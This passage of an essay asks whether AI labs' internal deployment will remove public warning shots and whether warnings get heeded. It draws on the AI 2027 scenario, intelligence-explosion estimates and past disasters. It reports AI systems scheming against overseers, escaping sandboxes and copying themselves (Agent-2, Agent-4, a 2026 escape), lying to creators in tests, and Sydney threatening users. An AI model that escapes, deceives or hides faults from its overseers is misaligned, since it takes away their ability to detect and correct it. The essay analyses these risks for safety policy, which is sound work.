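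METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A company can withdraw a product or tell its staff to stop using a model, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR therefore compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers must take strong security measures long before deployment.

METR also argues that the public can sometimes protect itself without an accident to warn it, as long as it has the right information. For example, developers of image generators have versions without safeguards, which can produce a realistic photograph of almost anything. People who know that these versions exist can be suspicious of photographs, which makes them harder to fool.

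METR thinks tests before release are probably necessary to stop outsiders from misusing a model, but it wants companies to test earlier as well, at the latest before a model is widely used internally. That would solve the problem of timing, but it would not warn anyone outside the company if only the company sees the results. METR therefore also asks for disclosure and stronger protection of whistleblowers, though it grants that secrecy about a model provides a little security.

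### A few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more worried about how few people would be looking for faults. His AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, assumes that a company may well build AGI before 2030. He guessed in 2025 that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appeared. He expects their leaders to wait longer before announcing AGI, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop. Automation would make the delay easier, since the project would need fewer people.

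On his account, a few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds of AI failure. Some faulty systems do nothing to hide the fault, so people notice it and fix it. Others try to keep people from noticing, and if such a system is more capable than its overseers, a single failure could be catastrophic. He compares AI developers with rocket engineers, who know the laws of physics and run detailed simulations but still lose rockets on launch, and can then correct the design and try again. AI developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes a system's goals, and they might not get a second attempt.

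More people would be more likely to spot a fault, though they could not quickly supply the missing theory. Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about it and concluded that the test was safe. He expects an AGI project to have similarly important arguments, but with fewer calculations and more guesswork.

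Kokotajlo used to think openness would do harm by speeding up the race. He now believes that rivals will go nearly as fast as they can anyway, and that foreign spies will find out what is happening even if the public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He proposes a compromise in which the weights stay secret but the public knows what the best systems can do, and at least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model in internal use.

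The range of 10 to 1,000 is a guess, and researchers with this kind of access could not see everything employees see. AI Futures Project presents the policy proposals as tentative, and Kokotajlo is more confident about the problem than about his solution. Still, his argument holds even if everyone in the small group is honest and capable, because they would be under pressure to finish and have few people to contradict them.

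### What happens to each feedback channel

Feedback from harm to users shrinks the most, because the only users are employees and a company can deal with their problems privately. An engineer who loses a week's work to a faulty agent will complain to a manager, and courts and newspapers will not hear about it.

If laboratories keep their best systems internal, independent researchers can still study released products, but not the most capable models. Stix and colleagues point out that for a decade anyone could follow AI progress through public products and extrapolate from it. Outsiders would no longer be able to do this, and might go on planning for a pace of progress that is years out of date.

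When AI automates research inside laboratories, economic disruption comes late. An AI company employs too few people to affect national statistics, so it could automate its entire research department without visibly changing the unemployment rate. Older models on sale might still displace many workers, but that would reveal nothing about their successors.

A software intelligence explosion would not change the visible footprint of data centres, so satellite images would not reveal it. Stix and colleagues conclude that such an explosion "may not produce any externally visible warning shots".

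Companies still disclose information, but only what they choose to or what the law requires. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that California's SB 53, for example, covers catastrophic risk from internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems but can often get it only through oversight. Leaks become rarer as fewer people know the secret, though no company can rule them out.

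The argument applies least well to harm to third parties. As the Hugging Face incident showed, an agent can attack another company from inside a laboratory, and the victim will usually notice. People who expect the warnings to disappear must therefore believe that such accidents will be rare, or that a sufficiently capable system will avoid them until it is too late to respond.

### AI 2027, month by month

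*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story about lost feedback. As a scenario, it can show how the parts of an argument fit together and who would know what, but it is not evidence that anything in it will happen. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose every event, although they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote that their uncertainty grew substantially for events after 2026, that progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, and that 2027 was only the most likely single year.

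The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. By the end of 2026 the public has had some ordinary warnings. The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people have protested against AI in Washington. After that, insiders see developments that the public does not.

| 2027 | OpenBrain | Governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Its new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of progress in algorithms. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself. OpenBrain decides not to release it. | A few dozen US officials know its full capabilities, and so do Chinese spies. | Has only older models. |
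| February | Detects the theft of Agent-2's weights and tells the White House. | US officials receive a briefing on Agent-2's hacking ability. China steals the model. | Still has no access to Agent-2. |
| March and April | Builds Agent-3, which automates coding. The safety team cannot tell whether training has made it more honest or a better liar. | The President and his advisers will soon see an early version. | Has no access to Agent-3. |
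| May | Has no near-term plans to release either model. | The President's circle thinks AGI is imminent. Britain's AI Security Institute knows nothing, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only external deployment. | Most people, including academics and journalists, underestimate the pace. |
| June | Makes about a year of progress in algorithms every month. Most of its human researchers can no longer contribute much. | The White House has yet to grasp how far AI now dominates the research. | Sees none of the acceleration directly. |
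| July | Announces AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. | Officials learn that the model could help terrorists if they stole its weights. | Can use Agent-3-mini, which outside evaluators received only a week earlier. |
| August | Runs far ahead of DeepCent, its nearest rival in China. | The White House plans for a rogue AI and for attacks on Chinese data centres. Close allies get limited access to Agent-3. | Argues about jobs and about what Agent-3-mini cannot do. |
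| September | Builds Agent-4. Safety researchers gather evidence that it is working against them and circulate a memo. | Officials are growing nervous about the speed of progress. | Has never heard of Agent-4. |
| October | Its researchers and executives argue over whether to stop using Agent-4. | Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee. | Learns of Agent-4 when a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. |

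The public thus finds out through a single leak. The leak is a warning shot with an immediate political effect, and twenty per cent of Americans come to name AI as the country's most important problem. But by then OpenBrain has given Agent-4 significant control of its daily operations, including its cybersecurity. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and the committee has to make its hardest decision almost as soon as it is formed. AI 2027 has two endings from this point, one in which the project slows down and one in which the race continues.

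In the story, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March and releases the smaller version in July. That four-month delay is shorter than the six months OpenAI kept GPT-4 before releasing it, but OpenBrain's research has sped up in the meantime. At the June rate, four months of research produce about four years' worth of ordinary progress in algorithms, so the public falls much further behind even though the delay has not grown.

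In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is deeply unpopular well before the leak, mostly because people think AI will take their jobs. The spread of AI through the economy has created political will, as Erdil and Barnett would expect, but it has not produced the evidence about Agent-4 that people would need to decide what to do.

The story is pessimistic partly because of choices that could easily have gone the other way. By 2027 OpenBrain's models reason in a form that humans can't read. "AI 2027" says that if models continued to reason mostly in honest, readable English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be more optimistic. The British institute is uninformed because of how an agreement defines one word, which better legal drafting could fix.

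### How many years of progress might fit into one

In a simple calculation, Stix and colleagues suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, so that a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. If an AI system raised the yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold, an ordinary year's gain would take half a year, since 9^0.5 = 3.

They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but by *AI 2027*'s measure it only doubles the speed. Efficiency triples in an ordinary year, so three ordinary years multiply it by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. A company working three times as fast would make that 27-fold gain in one year, and would finish an ordinary year's work in four months. The calculation also holds the speed-up constant, so it leaves out the loop in which better systems make research even faster.

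Tom Davidson and a colleague at Forethought, a research organisation, tried to model that loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They estimated that if AI systems can fully automate AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means a year of overall AI progress at recent rates, including the part that came from growth in chips, but in the model all of the progress has to come from software.

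The result depends on how much faster research goes when AI systems take over, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and his colleague gave each of these a range and ran the model many times with different values. To set the range for the limit, Davidson asked various people to guess how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's, then had others review the guesses. When a reader challenged this range in a discussion of the paper, Davidson accepted that the uncertainty about the limit was much wider than the model allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

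Probabilities built on guesses like these deserve little weight, but they help show what a fairly moderate forecast would mean. About three years passed between the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the 2025 hacking operation in which an AI agent did most of the work. If a company privately made that much progress in one year, outsiders would miss a great deal, even though the change didn't happen overnight.

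### Would computing power stop the loop?

The most technical reply is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips, which more research effort alone can't supply. Erdil and Barnett made this case in their essay for Epoch AI. They had estimated that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if progress depended on research effort alone, but they doubt that it does. Of the fields they examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress in software, each at around three to four times a year, which suggests that the experiments matter.

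The outcome then depends on how well research effort can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is below one, each input needs the other, and adding more of only one eventually achieves almost nothing. No one has a good estimate for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett use an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, they say, the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient. Under the economists' standard formula, if effort and computing power have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.7, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could speed up research only about fivefold on the same chips.

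*AI 2027* includes a bottleneck of this kind. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed, but its progress in algorithms is only four times as fast as before. That would fit under the fivefold ceiling, but by September progress is 50 times as fast, which would far exceed it. The scenario therefore depends on AI researchers being far better than people at choosing experiments, so that they learn much more from each hour of computing.

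Nobody knows whether such researchers are possible. A factory is a poor comparison for a laboratory where both the workers and the experiments are software, but the reply is still serious, and the 50-fold figure is only an assumption.

Even a loop that stops early could remove some of the warnings. At the ordinary rate of threefold a year, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about two years, but a company running such a loop might make it privately in a few months. Once the loop stopped, outsiders would have a chance to catch up. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two further loops, in which AI improves chip design and then chip production. Those loops run through factories and suppliers, where many more people can see what is happening. If computing power is the bottleneck, the hidden period is probably short.

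### Revenue, rivals and leaks

A company also has to pay for its chips. Erdil and Barnett expect AI revenue to come mainly from ordinary work, and OpenAI's "flywheel" depends on customers, so a company that stopped releasing models might soon run out of money for research.

This is a good reason to expect companies to release models, but not their best ones. OpenBrain sells Agent-3-mini and keeps Agent-3, and a real company could do the same as long as its weaker model was better than anything its rivals sold. Some companies also depend less than others on selling models. A critic quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* thinks Google would be much more likely than OpenBrain to use a vastly improved model internally, and much less likely to sell it directly to the public. The need for revenue therefore keeps some feedback coming, but the company can choose how far the models it sells lag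 behind its best one, and so how outdated that feedback is.

Rivals limit how much a leading company can hide. If three companies are within a few months of one another, one of the others will probably release something close to what the leader is hiding, and the public will learn roughly what is possible. In *AI 2027* this happens in July, when trailing American companies release models that approach OpenBrain's automated coder from January. Competition gives the public less warning if the leader is pulling away, because a rival's product then shows only what the leader's older models could do.

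Leaks are harder to assess. Hundreds of employees know about a large project, and some may tell friends or former colleagues about it, or speak out because they feel guilty. Automation replaces some of these employees with AI agents, which are easy to keep from leaking because the company can read everything they write and erase their memory daily. An employee who does speak up may have trouble finding an audience, because "our AI is speeding up our research" sounds like an advertisement. Leaked documents would be more convincing, as they are in the scenario.

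Kokotajlo accepts that secrecy might fail for another reason. If AGI has to learn continuously from millions of conversations with customers, no company could train it in private, and he says he would be glad to be wrong on this point. His comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests that secrecy is more likely to fail only partly, with a foreign intelligence service learning the secret but not the legislature, which would give the public no warning.

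### Harm before anyone outside uses the system

Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that risks arise mainly from deployment supports a simpler reply. If a model causes harm only once people outside the laboratory use it, feedback begins at the same time, and society loses nothing by waiting until then for it.

METR identifies three dangers that can arise before a system is released: theft, misuse by insiders and misbehaving agents. Stix and colleagues add that a small group with sole control of a very capable system could gain enormous economic or political power, perhaps enough to threaten an elected government. Even if none of these harms occurs, a society that first encounters a technology after several years of hidden progress has to adapt to all of that progress at once.

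This answer is in some tension with the claim that warnings will disappear. If internal systems are dangerous to outsiders, some of them should cause accidents that outsiders notice, and those accidents are warnings. Hugging Face, for example, could discover that something had broken into its systems whether or not it was OpenAI's customer. The worry that laboratories will give no warning makes most sense if the early failures are invisible or the first visible one is beyond repair.

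That could happen if a system is scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Like a deceptively aligned system, a competent schemer would leave few clues, even for the people who work with it daily. So far, researchers have seen some incompetent scheming in controlled tests. If systems remain clumsy for a long time before they become good at hiding, there will be plenty of warnings inside the laboratory, and the problem will be getting them to people outside. But even insiders may miss the clumsy stage if rapid internal progress shortens it to a few weeks.

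## The case that warnings go unheeded on either path, and the record of past disasters

The first two cases differ on whether warnings will reach the public, but both rest on the assumption that warnings do some good once they arrive. People who hold the third view doubt this, and expect governments to explain a bad event away, get used to it or fix the wrong thing, whether it happens in a thousand hospitals or in one laboratory. If they are right, society wouldn't use the extra time that slow diffusion would give it, or act on the evidence that more openness about internal research would produce.

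Many of the people who argue that warnings will go unheeded want to halt the development of superintelligence now, so they have a motive for telling others not to wait. But their argument depends on how people respond to danger, and there is some evidence of that in past disasters.

### The "no fire alarm" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known version of the argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not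 to care.

The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are also trying to appear calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but it solves this problem. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky thinks that people are waiting for a similar signal before they start work on the dangers of AGI, and that it will never come. One reason is that a technology can seem decades away even to the people about to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

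People outside the leading project have even less chance of foreseeing a breakthrough, because it depends on what the best-informed people know. When his reactor was nearly ready, Fermi knew it would work, while other physicists could reasonably have kept saying it was "fifty years" away. AI progress inside laboratories would make this worse, since the best-informed people would be a few employees who may not be free to talk.

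Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Most of them had just agreed that AGI was far off. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and another, also tentatively, suggested a high score on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in reading. He took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from any worked-out model of progress.

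The signs of progress are also ambiguous. When a computer does something that people associated with general intelligence, they can conclude either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than they thought. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the second conclusion was mostly correct. Sceptics can dismiss the next achievement in the same way, and sometimes they will be right.

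The argument's assumption that people who say AGI may be near will look foolish has aged badly. By 2025, OpenAI was publishing policy recommendations about superintelligence. But Yudkowsky allowed that such talk might become respectable shortly before AGI arrives, so his prediction is hard to test. Respectable talk of AGI could mean either that he overestimated the embarrassment or that AGI is close. He was also writing mainly about whether people will know that AGI is near, and they could know that without agreeing that it is dangerous.

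### Do people need an alarm?

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less careful, but she doubts that fire alarms remove that fear, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. A 1979 fire in a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners were apparently reluctant to leave before finishing their meals or paying.

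She argues more broadly that people often act on dangers that never had an alarm. A few biologists worried about early experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Their concern grew and led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, although other scientists opposed them to the end. In her account, someone says they smell smoke, someone else goes to look, and the group gradually becomes more worried. Embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. She admits that the process doesn't look obviously good enough for AI.

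Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the alarm sounds partly because the university will penalize them if they don't. Whoever wrote that rule did so long before any fire, and so didn't risk looking frightened. Governments could do the same for AI by deciding in advance which findings would require which actions.

A commenter on her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that this partly supports Yudkowsky, because if alarms don't arise naturally and take money and effort to build, people are in a bad position to face a danger for which nobody has built one. This seems right, and it shifts the argument to preparation. Whether a warning works depends on what people have agreed to do when they receive it, and they can change that before it comes.

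### Near misses that reassure

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a different objection. On this view, a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from what they observe. When a model behaves strangely, whether people see a warning depends on what they already believe about AI. Someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to being convinced by any particular event.

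Near misses are the hardest warnings to interpret. Officers came close to launching nuclear weapons by mistake several times during the Cold War, and some people find that history reassuring because nobody launched one.

Gwern connects this with "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation comes to accept faults that once worried it. After a plane crash or an explosion at a steel plant, investigators usually find earlier faults that the staff knew about but had decided were harmless, because nothing bad had followed and they had reasons to keep working. People reacted similarly to "Sydney", the Bing chatbot. It threatened its users but couldn't carry out the threats, so people laughed, and some set its words to music. Microsoft patched its behaviour. When similar personalities appeared in later models, partly because those models had learned from text about Sydney, hardly anyone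 was surprised.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this point to laboratory evidence. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in tests, and the article describes the response as "a collective shrug". There was a reason to stay calm about each result, for instance that the model tried to escape only occasionally, that the test was contrived, or that the model was perhaps playing a role. Some of these reasons were good, which is part of why such warnings go unheeded.

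Gwern's objection shows how a warning can fail, but warnings don't always fail. After its model escaped from the sandbox in 2026, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, even though nothing terrible had happened and it could have called the escape a harmless bug.

A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests a partial answer to the circularity, which is to design a demonstration early and ask the intended audience, such as politicians or military officers, to agree beforehand that its success would require action. For example, a minister might agree in January that a model able to take over a replica of the power grid would need new controls before release. If a model did so in October, the minister could still find an excuse not to act, but it would be more awkward to make.

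### Eight criteria for a successful warning

The 2026 analysis that distinguishes warning shots from successful warning shots gives eight criteria for success. It was written by people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it with today's understanding, and who want an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI. They therefore take effective action to mean restraint, and they count a warning as failed if the response goes into resilience.

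They apply the criteria to pandemics, several military uses of AI, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as water or power. They leave the eighth criterion out of their own assessments because it depends mostly on people's preparations and very little on the event. The table covers the cyberattack. Its last column changes the aim from restraint to better defences, as Kapoor and Narayanan would want.

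| Criterion | What it requires | If success means restraint | If success means better defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible. | Met. Such attacks have already happened. | Met. |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent something worse. | Possibly met. | Probably met, if utilities act quickly. |
| Visceral | It makes an impression. | Met, if daily life stops. | Met, though a smaller impression may do. |
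| Sudden | It happens fast enough to give people a shared moment. | Doubtful. Attacks may increase gradually. | Less important. A steady run of attacks can also justify spending. |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need convincing. | Doubtful, unless the damage or the AI's role is extraordinary. | Less important. |
| Attributable to AI | People believe that AI caused it. | Probably met. | Hardly matters. Utilities need to know how the attackers got in. |
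| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development. | Unlikely. | Unnecessary. |
| Response available | A workable policy and its advocates are ready. | Weak. Proposals for a halt exist but would be very hard to carry out. | Met. Engineers know many of the remedies. |

Attackers could disrupt infrastructure long before AI agents existed. In 2015 a cyberattack cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. The Ukrainian attack was technically more impressive, since the American one never reached the pipeline's controls. But the American attack made a far greater impression because drivers queued for petrol and bought it in a panic. It no doubt also drew more attention because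 it happened in the United States, which has so much influence over AI and the news.

It is harder for an attack involving AI to surprise people, because films and experts have been predicting such attacks for years. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, but few people would have been surprised to learn that it had.

People might well blame AI for a larger attack, as they did after the breaches in Mexico. But they could blame AI without wanting less of it. After the 2025 hacking operation, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defence. Other companies would probably say the same after a worse attack, and many utilities would buy their products. If the attacker were a hostile state during a larger crisis, people would mostly blame the state.

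A shock can even speed up the technology that caused it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year the US Congress had passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Americans heeded the warning by racing the Soviet Union. If a Chinese AI system shut down a power grid, the US government might respond in the same way.

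By the authors' standard, a cyberattack would probably fail as a warning. If better defences count as success, it would probably succeed, and the Colonial Pipeline attack already has to some extent. Later that month, the US government began requiring pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. The authors could reply that this kind of response worries them, because reporting rules and backup systems make sense against criminals with AI tools but wouldn't do much against a superintelligence that could defeat any defence people built. The two sides disagree because they fear different things, and a cyberattack by criminals couldn't show which side is right.

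### Getting used to it

Harm that grows slowly may never produce the sudden moment that the criteria require. The same analysis gives armed robots as an example. Police used drones to drop tear gas in 2018 and 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response. Drones hunted soldiers in Ukraine in 2024. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and their defence ministry counted nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first three months of that year. People might have been horrified if they had seen all of this for the first time on one day, but each step was only slightly worse than the last, and most coverage presented it as defence industry news.

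Ukraine's General Staff credits the robots with reducing casualties among its personnel by up to 30%. A public that hears this may reasonably want more robots.

If Anyone Builds It predicts the same for AI systems that try to escape. People will take little notice when a system tries slightly harder than the last one, and by the time one succeeds, escape attempts will no longer be news. The article adds that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. Danger may stay low for a long time and then rise sharply, in which case past damage would be a poor guide to future damage.

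Public indifference to warnings is a more direct threat when AI spreads through the economy than when it advances inside laboratories, because people can get used only to failures they see. Voters may lose interest in the same repeated failures that give hospitals and courts practice in responding. Inside a laboratory, employees may get used to failures instead, which is worrying if they are the only people watching.

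Early writers on AI safety often assumed that there would be no meaningful warning before a catastrophe. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that this now seems less likely, partly because models are very good at some things and bad at others, and because a takeoff might be slow or fizzle out. It predicts that warnings will be ambiguous and criticizes the near absence of work on how to respond to them.

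### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power offers the clearest test of whether governments ignore warnings, because three serious accidents produced three different responses.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on the health of workers or the public. About 140,000 people left the area anyway. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident and a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

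The Three Mile Island accident injured nobody, but the American response was extensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its rules on emergency planning, operator training and control room design, and posted at least two of its inspectors to each plant. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident affected nuclear regulation more than any other single event. By December 1979 the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose members inspect one another's plants and compare results.

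France and the Netherlands sent observers after the accident, and Sweden's debate over nuclear power intensified. But no treaty followed, because the accident had harmed no other country and the United States could correct the faults by itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, reviewed its voluntary standards and in 1982 began sending safety missions to countries that invited them.

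Three Mile Island counts against the third view. American companies cancelled many planned reactors in the following years, and the government approved no new ones until 2012. High costs also discouraged the industry, but a near miss with no detectable victims contributed to decades of restraint. People who want to halt AI hope a warning shot would do the same. Such restraint may not be wise, though. Fear of nuclear power probably kept some coal plants open, and coal smoke kills people every year.

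A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing at first. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected high radiation, and Swedish pressure forced the Soviet government to admit the accident. It evacuated about 116,000 people but didn't give a full account abroad until late August.

Governments then moved quickly, adopting two conventions through the IAEA on 26 September, five months after the explosion. One covered early notification of nuclear accidents and the other covered assistance. The notification convention requires a country to report the time, place and nature of any accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border, as the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* explains. It entered into force on 27 October 1986 and has 136 parties, including a few international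 organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The IAEA made this speed possible. The Soviet Union and its Western rivals were already members and trusted its experts, and its staff knew how to draft treaties. Without it, governments would first have had to agree on who should hold the meeting. Governments also chose a fairly easy problem. The conventions required countries to warn and help one another, which was a small burden, and set no rules for building or running reactors.

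Chernobyl also shows that a government can fail to keep a disaster secret even when it controls the newspapers, because the wind carried radiation to other countries, which detected it. A laboratory that wanted to hide a dangerous AI failure usually wouldn't have to worry about outsiders detecting it, unless the system damaged somebody else's computers.

The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 received the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents, but the international response was a non-binding action plan. The notification and assistance conventions were already in force, so the most obvious legal gap had closed, and the absence of a new treaty is weak evidence that governments had become complacent or learned nothing. Still, the response shows that even an accident with the highest rating doesn't reliably lead to binding rules.

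### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. Two years later, as Grace recounts, the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the idea, and several countries banned some uses of CFCs. The industry then lobbied successfully against stronger controls until 1985, when scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which has since cut ozone-depleting substances by about 98% from 1990 levels.

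The discovery of the hole made a treaty more urgent, but most of the groundwork was already in place. The UN Environment Programme had set up a forum for negotiation. DuPont, the leading American producer, had been developing substitutes and came to support regulation, so the strongest opponent of a treaty now had something to gain from it. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, found the science convincing and helped persuade a government that generally disliked regulation. The problem, a remedy and political support had come together, as Kingdon would expect.

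The ozone hole also counts against a strict reading of the eight criteria. It developed over years and nobody could attribute a specific death to it, yet measurements and a frightening map were enough to make governments act. This suggests that laboratory evidence could lead to action on AI without a disaster, at least if most experts agreed on what it meant. But countries could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep using refrigerators. Nobody has a similar substitute for superintelligence, although advocates of a halt would say that more limited AI could supply most of the benefits.

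### COVID-19 and the next pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best historical evidence for the third view. It caused between 15 and 35 million excess deaths, and almost everyone noticed it. It also came after earlier warnings. Governments strengthened the rules on reporting outbreaks after SARS spread in 2003. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, experts called for much better preparation, but little followed.

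Governments know many measures that would help against another pandemic, such as storing protective equipment, testing sewage for new viruses, planning how to distribute vaccines and improving the air in public buildings. They have done surprisingly little of this. Members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and took more than three years to finish it. The agreement has no means of enforcement, the United States has stayed out, and negotiators postponed the difficult question of how countries should share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them.

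If Anyone Builds It concentrates on research that makes viruses more infectious or more lethal. Experts worried about accidents in laboratories doing this work before COVID-19. Afterwards, many scientists thought an accident might have caused the pandemic, while others strongly disagreed. The article argues that even a small chance of this should have stopped the riskiest work, which few scientists do and which has produced little benefit. But in August 2025 the work was continuing in most of the world, although the United States seemed inclined to end public funding for it. The dispute over the pandemic's origin had also made the subject more partisan, so the pandemic may have made the problem harder to solve.

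The world responded strongly to the harm COVID-19 was causing. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence and developed vaccines with remarkable speed, and governments spent vast sums and closed much of their economies. But once people were tired and the money had gone, governments responded weakly to the chance of another pandemic. This matters for AI because a warning shot is meant to prompt action against a danger that hasn't arrived yet.

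### What separates the cases

| Case | Was the cause clear? | Did harm cross borders? | What was ready? | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | A national regulator with the power to act | Voluntary measures |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes, across Europe | A body that both sides in the Cold War trusted | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Much less than at Chernobyl | The same body, and the conventions | A non-binding plan |
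| Ozone hole, 1985 | Largely, after a decade of research | Yes, worldwide | A forum for negotiation and substitutes in development | The Montreal Protocol in two years |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | The virus, yes; its origin, no | Yes, worldwide | A health agency and many known remedies | A weak agreement in 2025 |

The amount of harm a disaster causes explains very little about the strength of the agreement that follows. COVID-19 killed millions but led to a weak agreement, while the agreement on the ozone hole was strong even though there were no identifiable victims. Binding agreements came when the cause was reasonably clear, several countries faced the same danger, and an existing body could bring them together. It also helped if the remedy was cheap or profitable for those who had to adopt it. An existing body is not enough when governments distrust each other, as they did during COVID-19.

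AI does badly on several of these points. After a serious failure, people might argue about whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or the person who misused it. No international body for AI combines technical knowledge and diplomatic standing as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. The leading companies and countries would also lose something valuable by slowing down. Narrower agreements, such as a duty to report accidents, look more plausible. Governments accepted a similar duty after Chernobyl.

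All this should carry limited weight, because five cases can't establish which of four or five conditions matters. Almost any outcome would fit some combination of them, and that combination is easy to find once the outcome is known. For example, if Fukushima had led to a treaty, someone could have found a combination that explained it.

The cases are also here because they are famous, so nobody can calculate from them how often warnings succeed. AI Impacts keeps a list of "warning signs" from other technologies, which it describes as events that activists used to argue for new policies and that shaped those policies for decades. Such a list will contain few warnings that everyone forgot, so it exaggerates how often warnings work. A list of only notorious failures to prepare would understate it. Both kinds of list leave out the dangers that engineers and officials removed before the public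 had heard of them.

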